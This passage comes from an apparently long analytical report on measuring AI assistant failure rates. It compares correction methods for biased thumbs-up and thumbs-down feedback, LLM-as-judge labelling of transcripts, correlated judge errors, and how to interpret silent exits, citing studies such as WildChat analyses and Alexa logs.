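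Researchers have studied this problem for longer in recommender systems, where the bias usually runs the other way. *Be Causal* (2021) credits Marlin and Zemel with the first study there, which assumed that people are more likely to rate things they like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) proposed correcting for this by weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that it would be given. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) points out that the weights came from either a randomised trial or outside information about users and items. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that correct the weights with a small set of unbiased ratings, though such ratings are costly. When the probability is small, a single rating can count as thousands, and *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems*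 (2022) describes a rescaled version of the estimator that reduces the resulting noise. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still calls setting the probabilities "a major challenge".

### A test on simulated chatbot feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, apply these ideas to language models and also try to correct the bias within each topic. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored four model answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. They sampled 5,000 prompts, for a total of 20,000 interactions, and counted a score of 7 or more as good. The experiment treats these scores as correct, so it tests whether a method can recover GPT-4's judgments, not whether the answers met anyone's needs.

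A clustering program sorted the prompts into 18 topics. Morandi and Viswanathan dropped the 9,768 interactions it could not place, leaving 10,232. The true quality, meaning the share of good answers, was 62.5%, so the failure rate was 37.5%.

They then hid the scores and simulated how users would rate the answers. In each topic, users rated good answers with a probability between 2% and 12%. They rated bad answers κ times as often, where κ was drawn separately for each topic from the range 1 to 10. Every rating was correct, so good answers got only thumbs-up and bad ones only thumbs-down. Users rated 16.7% of interactions, and 73.8% of the ratings were thumbs-down.

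| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted share of thumbs-up | 26.2% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | – |
| Topic model, same response rate for good and bad answers | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Topic model, one pair of response rates for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Topic model, separate response rates, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| One quality and one pair of response rates for the whole log | 37.1% | 18.7–58.6% |
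| Topic model, separate response rates, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

All the topic models are Bayesian, which means they start from a prior, a probability distribution over plausible values, and update it with the data. The four models with weak priors gave estimates from 30% to 85%, and only the model with informed priors had an interval that included the true value of 62.5%.

### Two counts and three unknowns

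Morandi and Viswanathan explain the failures as an identification problem. Let p be a topic's failure rate and g the probability that a user gives a thumbs-up after a good answer. The probability of a thumbs-down after a failure is then κg, which is the reporting rate r if thumbs-down are the only complaints. The log shows two numbers for the topic:

thumbs-up per answer = (1 − p)g

thumbs-down per answer = pκg.

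These two equations contain three unknowns, p, g and κ, so many combinations fit the counts equally well.

The running example has the same difficulty even with thumbs-up included, because the thumbs-up count adds one unknown along with one equation. Suppose users also clicked thumbs-up 3,600 times in the log of 100,000 conversations. In World A, where 10% of answers failed, users gave a thumbs-up to 4% of the 90,000 good answers, and κ is 5. In World B, where 40% failed, they gave a thumbs-up to 6% of the 60,000 good answers, and κ is 0.83.

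In the models with weak priors, setting κ to 1 supplies the missing equation but assumes away the bias, so the estimate is no better than weighting. Using one pair of response rates for all topics also makes the problem solvable, but the simulated rates differed between topics, and the error carried over into the quality estimates. With separate rates for each topic, there is a ridge of values that fit the data about equally well. Even a vague prior can then largely determine the answer, much as the starting guess does in EM.

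The informed model uses two priors to supply the missing information. One centres g on 7%, with about two-thirds of its probability between 4% and 11%. The other centres κ on 2.5, with about two-thirds between 1.4 and 4.6. Morandi and Viswanathan put no informative prior on quality. They argue that a prior near 60% would have improved the estimate but assumed the answer in advance.

The informed model and the one with κ fixed at 1 predicted the feedback counts about equally well, but one model's estimate was off by 8 percentage points and the other's by 26. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore advise against choosing a correction by how well it predicts the feedback.

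### The correction in one line

A short formula, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on κ. Let d be the share of ratings that are thumbs-down and u the share that are thumbs-up. Dividing the second equation above by the first gives d/u = κp/(1 − p), so

p = (d/κ) / (d/κ + u).

Dividing by κ reduces the number of thumbs-down ratings to what we would expect if dissatisfied users rated only as often as satisfied ones. The simulated log had d = 0.738 and u = 0.262.

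| Assumed κ | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 2.5 | 53% |
| 5 | 36% |

The estimate matches the true 37.5% only if κ is about 4.7. The estimated odds of failure, p/(1 − p), are inversely proportional to κ, so an analyst who assumes half the true κ gets twice the true odds.

Morandi and Viswanathan recommend varying the priors within plausible limits and distrusting the estimate if it changes dramatically. In the one-line version, raising κ from 1.4 to 4.6 lowers the estimated failure rate from 67% to 38%. The full model also has a prior on g, but its 95% interval for the failure rate, 28% to 62%, is no narrower than that range.

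### How far the simulation supports the method

Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the test with different limits on κ. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

| Highest possible κ | Unadjusted ratings | Weighting by topic | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The informed model is by far the best of the three when dissatisfied users rate more often, but the worst when they don't, because its priors then correct for a bias that doesn't exist. The last row is less extreme than it looks, since 30 is the upper limit and half the topics would typically have a κ below 5.5.

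They also did 50 runs of the setting with a limit of 10, with new response rates and ratings each time. The informed model's 95% interval contained the true quality in all 50 runs, while the interval from the model with κ fixed at 1 never did. The informed model's intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide, and its central estimate was too low in 45 runs.

These results are encouraging about the calculation but are weak evidence about real deployments, partly because the priors resemble the simulator. The simulator drew g evenly from 2% to 12%, so its average was 7%, exactly where the prior was centred. Users gave a thumbs-up to 4.37% of all interactions, and dividing that by 7% is enough to get 62.4%, almost exactly the true quality. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that this default prior was "calibrated once on a representative historical window for the UltraFeedback simulator".

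Both tests also used the same answers throughout, so the true quality was always 62.5%. Always guessing 50% would have given an error of 12.5 points, no worse than the informed model's error at either end of the table. A stronger test would vary the true quality and check whether the estimate changed with it.

The experiment used no production data, and real feedback is much sparser. Morandi and Viswanathan put typical feedback rates at 0.5% to 5%, compared with 16.7% in their simulation. At the 0.6% that Nam and colleagues found among Google developers, the 10,232 interactions would have about 61 ratings, or three or four per topic. *UXBench* (2026) found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants. It also counted 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones as negative signals. Including these signals would provide far more data, but each kind would need its own κ, and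 people sometimes rephrase a question after a good answer.

Dropping 49% of the interactions creates another gap. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a topic with too little data would weaken the whole estimate, and they found that the methods ranked the same when they changed the minimum topic size. But a provider wants the failure rate for all conversations, including unusual ones. If the half that fits into topics fails 10% of the time and the other half fails 30% of the time, the true rate is 20%, but even a perfect correction of the first half would give 10%.

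### Where an operator would get κ

The paper's abstract describes both priors as facts that an operator can read off any feedback channel without knowing which answers were good. The more careful discussion later in the paper explains that a dashboard shows how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down arrive per interaction, but not how likely users are to click after a good or bad answer. Calculating those likelihoods from the dashboard figures requires a guess at the true quality of the answers, which the method is supposed to estimate.

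Morandi and Viswanathan deny that this is circular. To calibrate the priors, they suggest assuming that half of all answers are good. The prior for g is then centred on twice the thumbs-up rate, and the prior for κ on the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. In their example, 5% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, so the priors are centred on 10% for g and 2 for κ. They argue that the priors are wide enough to absorb the error if the true share of good answers is anywhere from 30% to 70%.

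The trouble is that these centres give back the assumption. If κ = d/u, then d/κ = u, and the one-line correction becomes

p = u / (u + u) = 50%,

whatever the counts are. Dividing the thumbs-up rate by twice itself also gives 50%. The full model doesn't have to return exactly 50%, because its priors have some width, but both of them favour it.

The shortcut can badly distort an estimate made from real ratings. *Who's in Charge?* includes 563,612 ratings of Claude.ai, of which 79.8% were thumbs-up. The correction gives a failure rate of 9% with κ = 2.5, while the shortcut sets κ to 0.25 and gives 50%. The paper notes that people who rate are self-selected and that rated conversations may include too many very good and very bad ones, so the 9% isn't a reliable estimate either.

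The width of the priors is a better defence, but a limited one. For the same example, Morandi and Viswanathan calculate that true quality between 30% and 70% would imply a κ between 0.9 and 4.7, and say that this range fits comfortably within one standard deviation of the prior. The range is somewhat wider than that, since one standard deviation runs from 1.4 to 4.6 around the default centre and from 1.1 to 3.6 around the recalibrated one.

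Morandi and Viswanathan also call a range of 30% to 70% wider than is reasonable for any commercial product, yet their introduction cites a deployment outside it. Positive ratings put quality there at 34%, and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. Both figures come from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), which discloses an earlier version of the method. According to Morandi and Viswanathan, that version has no public experimental validation. If both figures are right, κ was about 9.5 and the true failure rate was 17%. Using a κ of 2.5 instead would give a failure rate of 44%.

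Their remaining argument is that κ describes how people use the buttons, so it should carry over from one version of an assistant to the next. They also cite industry surveys that find 1.5 to 6 times as much negative feedback as positive. But that ratio differs from κ because it also depends on how many answers are good. If 90% of answers are good and thumbs-down are twice as common as thumbs-up, κ is 18.

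### Ratings with an independent check

κ can be estimated if someone other than the user has judged a sample of the answers. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, provide such data for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. About 52% of the ratings were thumbs-down, but crowdworkers judged only about 17% of the bot's messages to be bad. The one-line correction needs a κ of about 5 to turn the first figure into the second.

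The actual difference in response rates was smaller. Applying the crowdworkers' judgments to the full counts suggests that users rated about 6.8% of bad messages and 3.3% of good ones, which makes κ about 2.1. With that κ, the correction gives a failure rate of 34%, roughly twice the crowdworkers' figure, because about half of the thumbs-down were on messages the crowdworkers considered good. Some of those users may have judged their own needs better than the crowdworkers did. Still, the correction assumes that every thumb matches the true outcome, as it does in the simulation, so it can be far off when users and judges disagree, even if κ is right.

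*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) estimates reporting behaviour without outside judges, using 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002 on eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other. About 99% of buyers' ratings were positive, but a third of buyers left no rating. The method assumes that traders either report their experience honestly or stay silent. When one side has left a rating, the analyst can see how often the other side also did, and how that varies with the reported outcome. The basic model has 15 unknowns and 16 possible combinations of ratings and silence, and Dellarocas and Wood proved that honest reporting makes the unknowns identifiable. They can't be identified without some restriction on what traders report after each outcome.

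The study's most detailed model estimated that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied. In the basic model, satisfied buyers left feedback 82% of the time, mildly dissatisfied ones 1.7% and very dissatisfied ones 41%. Overall, dissatisfied buyers were about a twentieth as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones, so κ was about 0.05. Fear of a bad rating in return, which chatbot users don't have, may explain some of this gap. The study is good evidence that modeling when people leave feedback can recover information from silence. But the method worked because two people could report on each transaction, and usually only one person can report on a chatbot's answer.

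### Comparing two versions without knowing κ

The correction is more useful for comparisons. Suppose 60% of ratings are thumbs-down for an old version of an assistant and 50% for a new one. The ratio d/u falls from 1.5 to 1, so if κ is the same for both, the odds of failure have fallen by a third. A failure rate of 10% would have fallen to about 7%, and one of 40% to about 31%.

Comparing two versions by complaints alone works only if users report the same share of failures in both. If thumbs-up ratings are counted as well, only κ has to stay the same. A redesign that makes the buttons smaller and halves both kinds of rating doesn't change their ratio. But if the failure rate stayed at 23% and κ fell from 5 to 3.3, perhaps because the new version's mistakes were harder to spot, the ratings would show the same apparent improvement.

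## The case for judging the transcripts instead

Exit models and corrected complaints can both miss failures that users don't notice, but those failures are still in the log. Anyone who looked up the tax deadline Anna was given could tell it was wrong. The fourth position is therefore that a provider should have a language model, usually called a "judge", read the conversations and label the failures. The results then depend on how good the judge is.

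### Failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. Potts and Sudhof started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, which people had with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. They removed immediate refusals and conversations with adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable content, then drew 100,000 of the rest at random. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model from Anthropic, gave each conversation one of four labels. A failure was "visible" if the user noticed and reacted, for example by correcting the assistant or repeating the request. It was "invisible" if the user didn't notice or didn't react, and "mixed" if the user reacted to some problems but missed others.

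The judge found failures in 62,557 conversations. Of these, 7,632 (12%) were visible, 49,368 (79%) invisible and 5,557 (9%) mixed. A visible failure is close to what this report calls a complaint. Counting the mixed cases too, users complained in 13,189 failed conversations, a reporting rate of about 21%. A provider that relied on those complaints would have estimated a failure rate of 13% instead of 63%.

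Potts and Sudhof also sorted the failures that users missed or ignored into eight types. The most common was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves with the problem unsolved and gives no sign that anything went wrong. This report calls that a silent exit after a failure. The next most common were the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the "confidence trap", a wrong answer that the assistant states confidently and the user accepts. Each of the three was more common than visible failure.

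Part of the 79% is due to conversation length. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to object. Among longer conversations, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%, so a provider shouldn't apply the 21% visible share to a log with a different mix of lengths.

### How far the judges agreed

Potts and Sudhof first had Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label raw transcripts, but the two models disagreed too often, so the researchers split the work into two stages. In the first, models tagged each turn using 50 signals about the assistant, such as a factual error, and 13 about the user, such as frustration. In the second, the judge received only a short report of the tags from Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used it to choose the final label.

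The table shows how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on a sample of 10,000 conversations. Cohen's kappa is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree.

| What the judges read | Kappa, failure labels | Disagreed on whether anything failed | Kappa, walkaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal report only | 0.84 | 7% | 0.81 |
| Transcript only | 0.62 | 22% | 0.16 |
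| Both | 0.77 | 12% | 0.59 |

Potts and Sudhof chose the first method and report 94% overall agreement. That figure averages four yes-or-no questions, one for each label, so two judges who choose different labels still count as agreeing on the two labels neither chose. Calculated from the published scores, the share of conversations to which the judges gave different labels was about 12% with this method and about 28% when they read only the transcripts.

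The improvement is real, but part of it comes from both judges reading the same summary. If all three models overlook a factual error, the summary omits it, and a judge that never sees the transcript can't catch it. Agreement on the tags was lower, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for missed intent. The drop for walkaways matters most to anyone studying silent exits, because when two of the strongest models of early 2026 read the actual conversations, they agreed on which were walkaways only slightly more often than they would by chance.

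None of these scores compares the judge's verdicts with the users' own. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 transcripts to develop the categories and supervised the models' work, but WildChat doesn't record whether people got what they needed. Some of the problem signals are also debatable, such as giving more than the user asked for or going ahead without asking a clarifying question, though many users would be happy with both. The 63% is therefore the failure rate according to the judge, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

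### The same prompts with newer models

WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of its single-message prompts to four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The judge found failures in 41.7% of the original answers and under 10% of the newer models' answers. Nearly all of the newer models' failures were still invisible.

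The second finding provides almost no evidence about users, because no user saw the new answers. The test also leaves out every failure that takes several turns to develop, such as when an assistant keeps repeating a mistake after the user corrects it. The prompts are from 2023 and 2024, and people may now bring harder problems.

The 41.7% failure rate is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If single-message conversations in the full sample had failed at that rate, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail for the total to reach 62,557. Either the 2,000 prompts were easier than average or the judge applied its labels differently. The direction of the change is more believable than either rate.

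Some of the apparent improvement may come from the judge. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 could reliably detect failures in WildChat because it was much more capable than the models that wrote the answers, but they acknowledge that this advantage disappears when a provider monitors its newest models. In the re-run, the judge was also one of the four models under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this can distort scores, because a judge that shares another model's mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Judges in that study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

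### What this means for exit-based models

Estimating the failure rate from exits misses failures that users don't notice, and even a rough count suggests that this is a serious problem. In World A, the earlier example in which 10,000 of 100,000 answers failed, the true failure rate would rise from 10% to 28% if a fifth of the other 90,000 answers were also wrong but users thought they were good. The log would still show 2,000 complaints, 38,000 silent exits and 60,000 users who continue, because the additional 18,000 users behave exactly as satisfied users do. A survival model therefore can't detect these failures, whatever it assumes about censoring.

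Exits could still provide information about some of the 79% of failures that are invisible. That category combines people who didn't notice a failure with people who noticed and said nothing, and the transcript rarely shows whether someone noticed. If Ben finds the right tax deadline elsewhere and closes the window, his failure is as invisible as Anna's, but his exit could contain information that hers can't. How strongly a walkaway indicates failure is a separate question.

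### Judges compared with users' objections

To replace the other methods, a judge has to recognise the failures that matter to users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which the user had objected to an answer. A model revised each answer twice, once with the objection and once without it. Another model checked whether each revision dealt with the problem. The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision written with the objection had succeeded. They gave a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the conversation and both revisions, but not the objection, and asked it to choose the better revision.

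| Model that revised the answers | Selected real cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the unfixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (much smaller) | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% |

The rest were ties. With Gemini's revisions, the judge would have done better by tossing a coin.

These percentages don't measure what share of failures a judge would find in a log. The cases are harder than average because a model couldn't fix them unaided, and choosing between two answers is a different task from deciding whether one of them failed. The reference labels are also weak. A model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed poorly with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.24), so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

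A second experiment has a more reliable reference because Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for instance by reversing a cause and its effect or deleting an essential step. The labels agreed well with human annotators (0.81), and the judge preferred the original answer to its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time. On the selected cases, where the two revisions also differed in many other ways, it preferred the fixed one 54.6% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 80.8% for Qwen's. The revisions written without feedback changed style relatively more, and the judge seems to have favoured those changes.

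A judge is also weaker on the kinds of mistake it would make itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected answer in 87.7% of the cases where it could have fixed the error by itself, but in 72.2% of those where it had needed the user's feedback. Mistakes of the second kind are likely to remain in a log when the assistant and the judge are equally capable models.

Before running the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside objections that reflected one person's taste or situation, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and says only afterwards that it should be vegan. A model classified 52% of the objections this way. Many of them would still be failures by this report's definition, since the answer didn't meet the user's need. If that user leaves without mentioning the diet, even a perfect judge of recipes would rate the answer a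 success.

### Looking for dissatisfaction in the text

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) uses 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify which of 824 user messages came immediately after such an answer, as 17.8% did.

The score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged messages that were correctly flagged, averaged across cut-offs from the strictest to the loosest. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

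| Method | Assistant's answer only | User's next message only | User's previous and next messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.1 with two examples | 18.9% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| BERT-small, trained on part of the data | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.2% |
| Outlier detection on OpenAI text embeddings | 26.2% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

The first column is the closest to a silent exit, where the log ends with the assistant's answer. GPT-5.1 was barely better than guessing there. BERT-small, a far smaller model, did better with the same input, but messages from one conversation could end up in both its training and test data, and its score varied widely between random splits. Most of the better results used a message the user wrote after the answer, which isn't available when someone leaves silently.

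It is hard to tell from a message whether a user is dissatisfied. One user typed "5 more" after a list of unusual uses for a brick, which looks like an ordinary request, but had marked the list as dissatisfying. A Japanese user who told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme was not dissatisfied. Because dissatisfaction differs from failure, a judge could do badly on this test and still be good at spotting wrong answers. The study is stronger evidence against using transcripts to infer how users feel than against using them to check whether answers were right.

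### What users added in their notes

In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students spent two weeks using a browser extension to submit ChatGPT conversations, along with their purpose, a note on the outcome and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers could retrieve transcripts for 194 conversations. They counted a conversation as a failure only when the note or rating showed that the student's goal had not been met, and found 45 failures, or about 23%. The average rating was 4.19, which on its own would suggest that little had gone wrong.

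In 11 of the 45 cases, the student was dissatisfied but neither the transcript nor the note gave enough evidence to identify the type of failure. One student wrote only that a piece of writing "still sounded very AI". In another case that looked like a success, the student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 out of 5 and described the responses as helpful. Only the note showed that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate, including some of the citations.

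A sufficiently careful judge might have checked those citations. Ojewale and colleagues didn't use one, so their study can't show how many of the 45 failures a judge would have missed. It does show that people know things about the outcome that they never type into the chat. The students' notes can also miss failures that a judge might catch, since a student who doesn't notice a fabricated source won't report it. The 23% isn't an estimate for all of the students' chats, because they were asked to choose ones worth reflecting on.

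### Why friction is a different quantity

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of a more recent assistant, found "friction" in 49.7% of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. This figure seems usable as a failure rate. The researchers, all at Stanford, worked with summaries from Clio, an Anthropic tool that has a model label conversations and reports only grouped results.

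Friction here means anything that slows a user's progress toward a goal, including a vague request or a round of clarifying questions. Users corrected the problem directly in about half of the conversations with friction, and 62% of those had a productive outcome. The friction came from the user alone in 19.4% of cases, the model alone in 38.6% and both in 42.0%. Friction caused by the model alone therefore appeared in about 19% of all conversations. Even this figure isn't a failure rate, because a conversation counts even if it has only one misunderstanding among ten good answers.

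The measure also leaves out conversations that count as failures in this report. Anna's conversation ran smoothly, so a judge looking for friction would probably miss the failure unless it checked the date. Shao and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't capture users who leave the chat altogether, which is the behaviour this report covers.

The difference in definition explains two results that seem to conflict. Potts and Sudhof found that users gave no sign of trouble in 79% of failed conversations, while Shao and colleagues found that users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Friction often becomes apparent in a transcript because the user tries to fix something, so a search for friction will tend to find the users who spoke up.

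The labels have had little testing. For each category, the researchers adjusted the instructions until Claude Haiku 4.5, which started at 56% accuracy, matched their own labels on all ten sample conversations. A perfect score on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on other conversations, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking any labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

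### Two judges with the same blind spot

Two judges can agree perfectly and still miss the same failures, so a provider without verdicts from users can't rely on agreement to show that the judges are accurate. Suppose 30% of answers fail, and both judges miss the same third of the failures but make no other errors. Each reports a failure rate of 20%, and their kappa is 1, so the provider can't tell from their labels that the reported rate is 10 percentage points too low.

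Real judges' errors also overlap, though not to this extreme. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several judges with human ratings on seven public datasets. On ratings of whole dialogues, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels, with an average weighted kappa of 0.61 versus 0.35. Noisy labels could explain some of that gap, since the human raters' agreement with one another was only 0.29. The overlap in specific errors is harder to dismiss. When Jev, a cheap classifier, was wrong and most confident, the language-model judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

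Adding more judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, which is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Chat logs may differ from these short questions, but Kohli found nearly the same figure on a test where judges pick the better of two chatbot responses.

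The EM algorithm doesn't solve this problem either. In 1979, Dawid and Skene used it to estimate each judge's error rate from the judges' agreement alone, treating the true label as a latent variable. Their method assumes that judges err independently given the true label, so it would estimate an error rate of zero for both judges above. In Kohli's tests, this method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even with access to the correct answers. To find the failures that all its judges miss, a provider needs labels from another source, and those labels would also let it correct the judges' count for their known error rates.

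## Whether leaving means failure, and who complains

How much a silent exit reveals depends on a and b, the probabilities that a user leaves silently after a failure and after a good answer. By Bayes' rule,

odds of failure after a silent exit = odds of failure after any answer × a/b.

If users are as likely to leave silently after a good answer as after a bad one, silent exits contain no information about failure. If 10% of answers fail and users are twice as likely to leave silently after a failure, 18% of silent exits follow a failure. If they are four times as likely, the share rises to 31%, so most silent exits still follow good answers. Correcting the complaint data depends instead on whether the failures users report resemble the ones they don't.

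### Good abandonment in web search

The question of whether leaving means failure came up in web search long before it came up with chatbots. Engineers generally took a search without a click as a bad sign, although someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, called this "good abandonment" and estimated how common it was at Google. They sampled 3,600 searches from the United States, Japan and China after which the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

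The researchers first judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. They found this possible for 19% to 32% of abandoned searches on computers, depending on the country, and for 32% to 55% on phones. These figures are deliberate upper bounds. The researchers then looked at the pages Google had actually returned for these potentially answerable searches, and judged that about 56% on computers and 70% on phones had clearly or possibly been answered. Those are roughly 14% of all abandoned searches on computers and 32% on phones. The researchers had to guess what each person wanted, but the difference between devices suggests that one value of b shouldn't be used for everybody.

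The share of exits that were successful isn't enough to calculate the ratio a/b, because that share also depends on how often searches fail. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to calculate the ratio for Microsoft searches, some of which produced AI-written answers. Trained judges watched recordings of whole search sessions and labelled 6,904 queries.

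| Outcome according to the judges | Queries | No click | Share without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful | 1,212 | 887 | 73% |
| Successful | 5,692 | 1,008 | 18% |

Users were about four times as likely to click nothing after an unsuccessful query as after a successful one. Even so, 53% of the queries without a click were successful. The ratio may be too high, because the judges inferred success partly from what the user did next. The sample also contains extra phone sessions and sessions with several queries. A user who didn't click may have searched again instead of leaving.

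The ratio is unlikely to be as high for a chat assistant. Most successful searches end in a click, which keeps b low, but a satisfied chat user often has nothing left to do except leave. In the 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, 63% of users left after one answer. If 10% of those first answers failed and every user who got a bad one left, then 59% of users with good answers must have left too. The ratio would then be 1.7, the highest possible with a 10% failure rate. A ratio of four would be possible only if about half of all first answers failed.

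Users' behaviour on the page helps only a little in telling successful exits from failed ones. Hwang and colleagues built a model that uses scrolling, time on the page and later rewording of the query. Among queries without a click, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for the older rule it replaced.

### Two rules for labelling exits

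Companies that learn from conversation logs have had to choose a rule for labelling failures without knowing a or b. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Amazon used to improve its voice assistant, Alexa. The system searched three months of logs from millions of customers for rewordings that turned failed requests into successful ones. It labelled a session a failure if the user interrupted with a command such as "stop", or left after Alexa had said it couldn't handle the request. It labelled every other session a success.

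This rule assumes that a is zero whenever Alexa seems to have handled the request, meaning that nobody then leaves silently after a failure. A user who leaves after hearing a confident wrong answer therefore counts as satisfied. The rule also assumes that b is zero after an error message.

That does less harm in Alexa's case than it would in an estimate of the failure rate. The system only had to pick the best of several wordings, and a mistake that affects all of them equally doesn't change their ranking. In tests on live traffic, the rewordings cut the rate of defective responses by more than 30%. A later Alexa paper, *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), lists abandonment as one of several signs of dissatisfaction and describes such signals as noisy.

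Another group at Amazon made nearly the opposite choice. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system that searches an AI agent's logs for dissatisfied users and traces the cause to faulty instructions or documents. The system treats "user ends session abruptly" as a high-confidence signal, along with a thumbs-down, and any one such signal is enough to trigger an investigation. If every silent exit counts as abrupt, this rule assumes that b is zero after any answer, meaning that no satisfied user leaves silently.

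Zhao and colleagues' paper isn't consistent about whether leaving means failure. The instructions for the model that detects dissatisfaction give "Never mind" and "Forget it" as examples of abandonment, but these are messages, not silence. The code gives abandonment a weight of 0.5, which is too low to reach the 0.7 threshold without another signal. The system was tested on 75 synthetic conversations, so the results can't show which version better matches how people behave.

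The choice of rule greatly changes the result in the running example, in which 2,000 users complained and 38,000 left silently. Suppose 1,000 of the silent users left right after the assistant said it couldn't help.

| Rule | Silent exits counted as failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 1,000 | 3% |
| *TRACE*, every silent exit abrupt | 38,000 | 40% |

### Exits that have nothing to do with the answer

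A user may even leave because the chatbot succeeded. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) reports that users abandoned 59.5% of chat sessions with the assistant in Adobe Express, a design tool, in August 2026. But when a user leaves the chat to export a finished design, the software records the export in a new session and counts the chat as abandoned. The paper doesn't report how many exits this affects. The definition of success matters at least as much. The share of chat sessions with a "meaningful action" ranged from 7.6% to 40.5% depending on which actions counted. All other sessions counted as abandoned, so the narrowest definition would have put abandonment at about 92%.

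Slow answers also make people leave. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used congestion at AI providers to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the text. On compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Slower answers had no detectable effect on which chatbot visitors preferred. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, users were also less likely to continue after congestion slowed a reply.

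In the running example with a = 0.60 and b = 0.356, a rise of only 1.3 points in silent exits, from 38% to 39.3%, would increase the estimated failure rate from 10% to about 15%, even if the answers were no worse. Congestion is also a problem for the earlier idea of comparing busy hours, when a provider uses a weaker model, with quiet ones. If replies are slower in busy hours, satisfied users will also leave more often then.

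### What happens after an unhelpful answer

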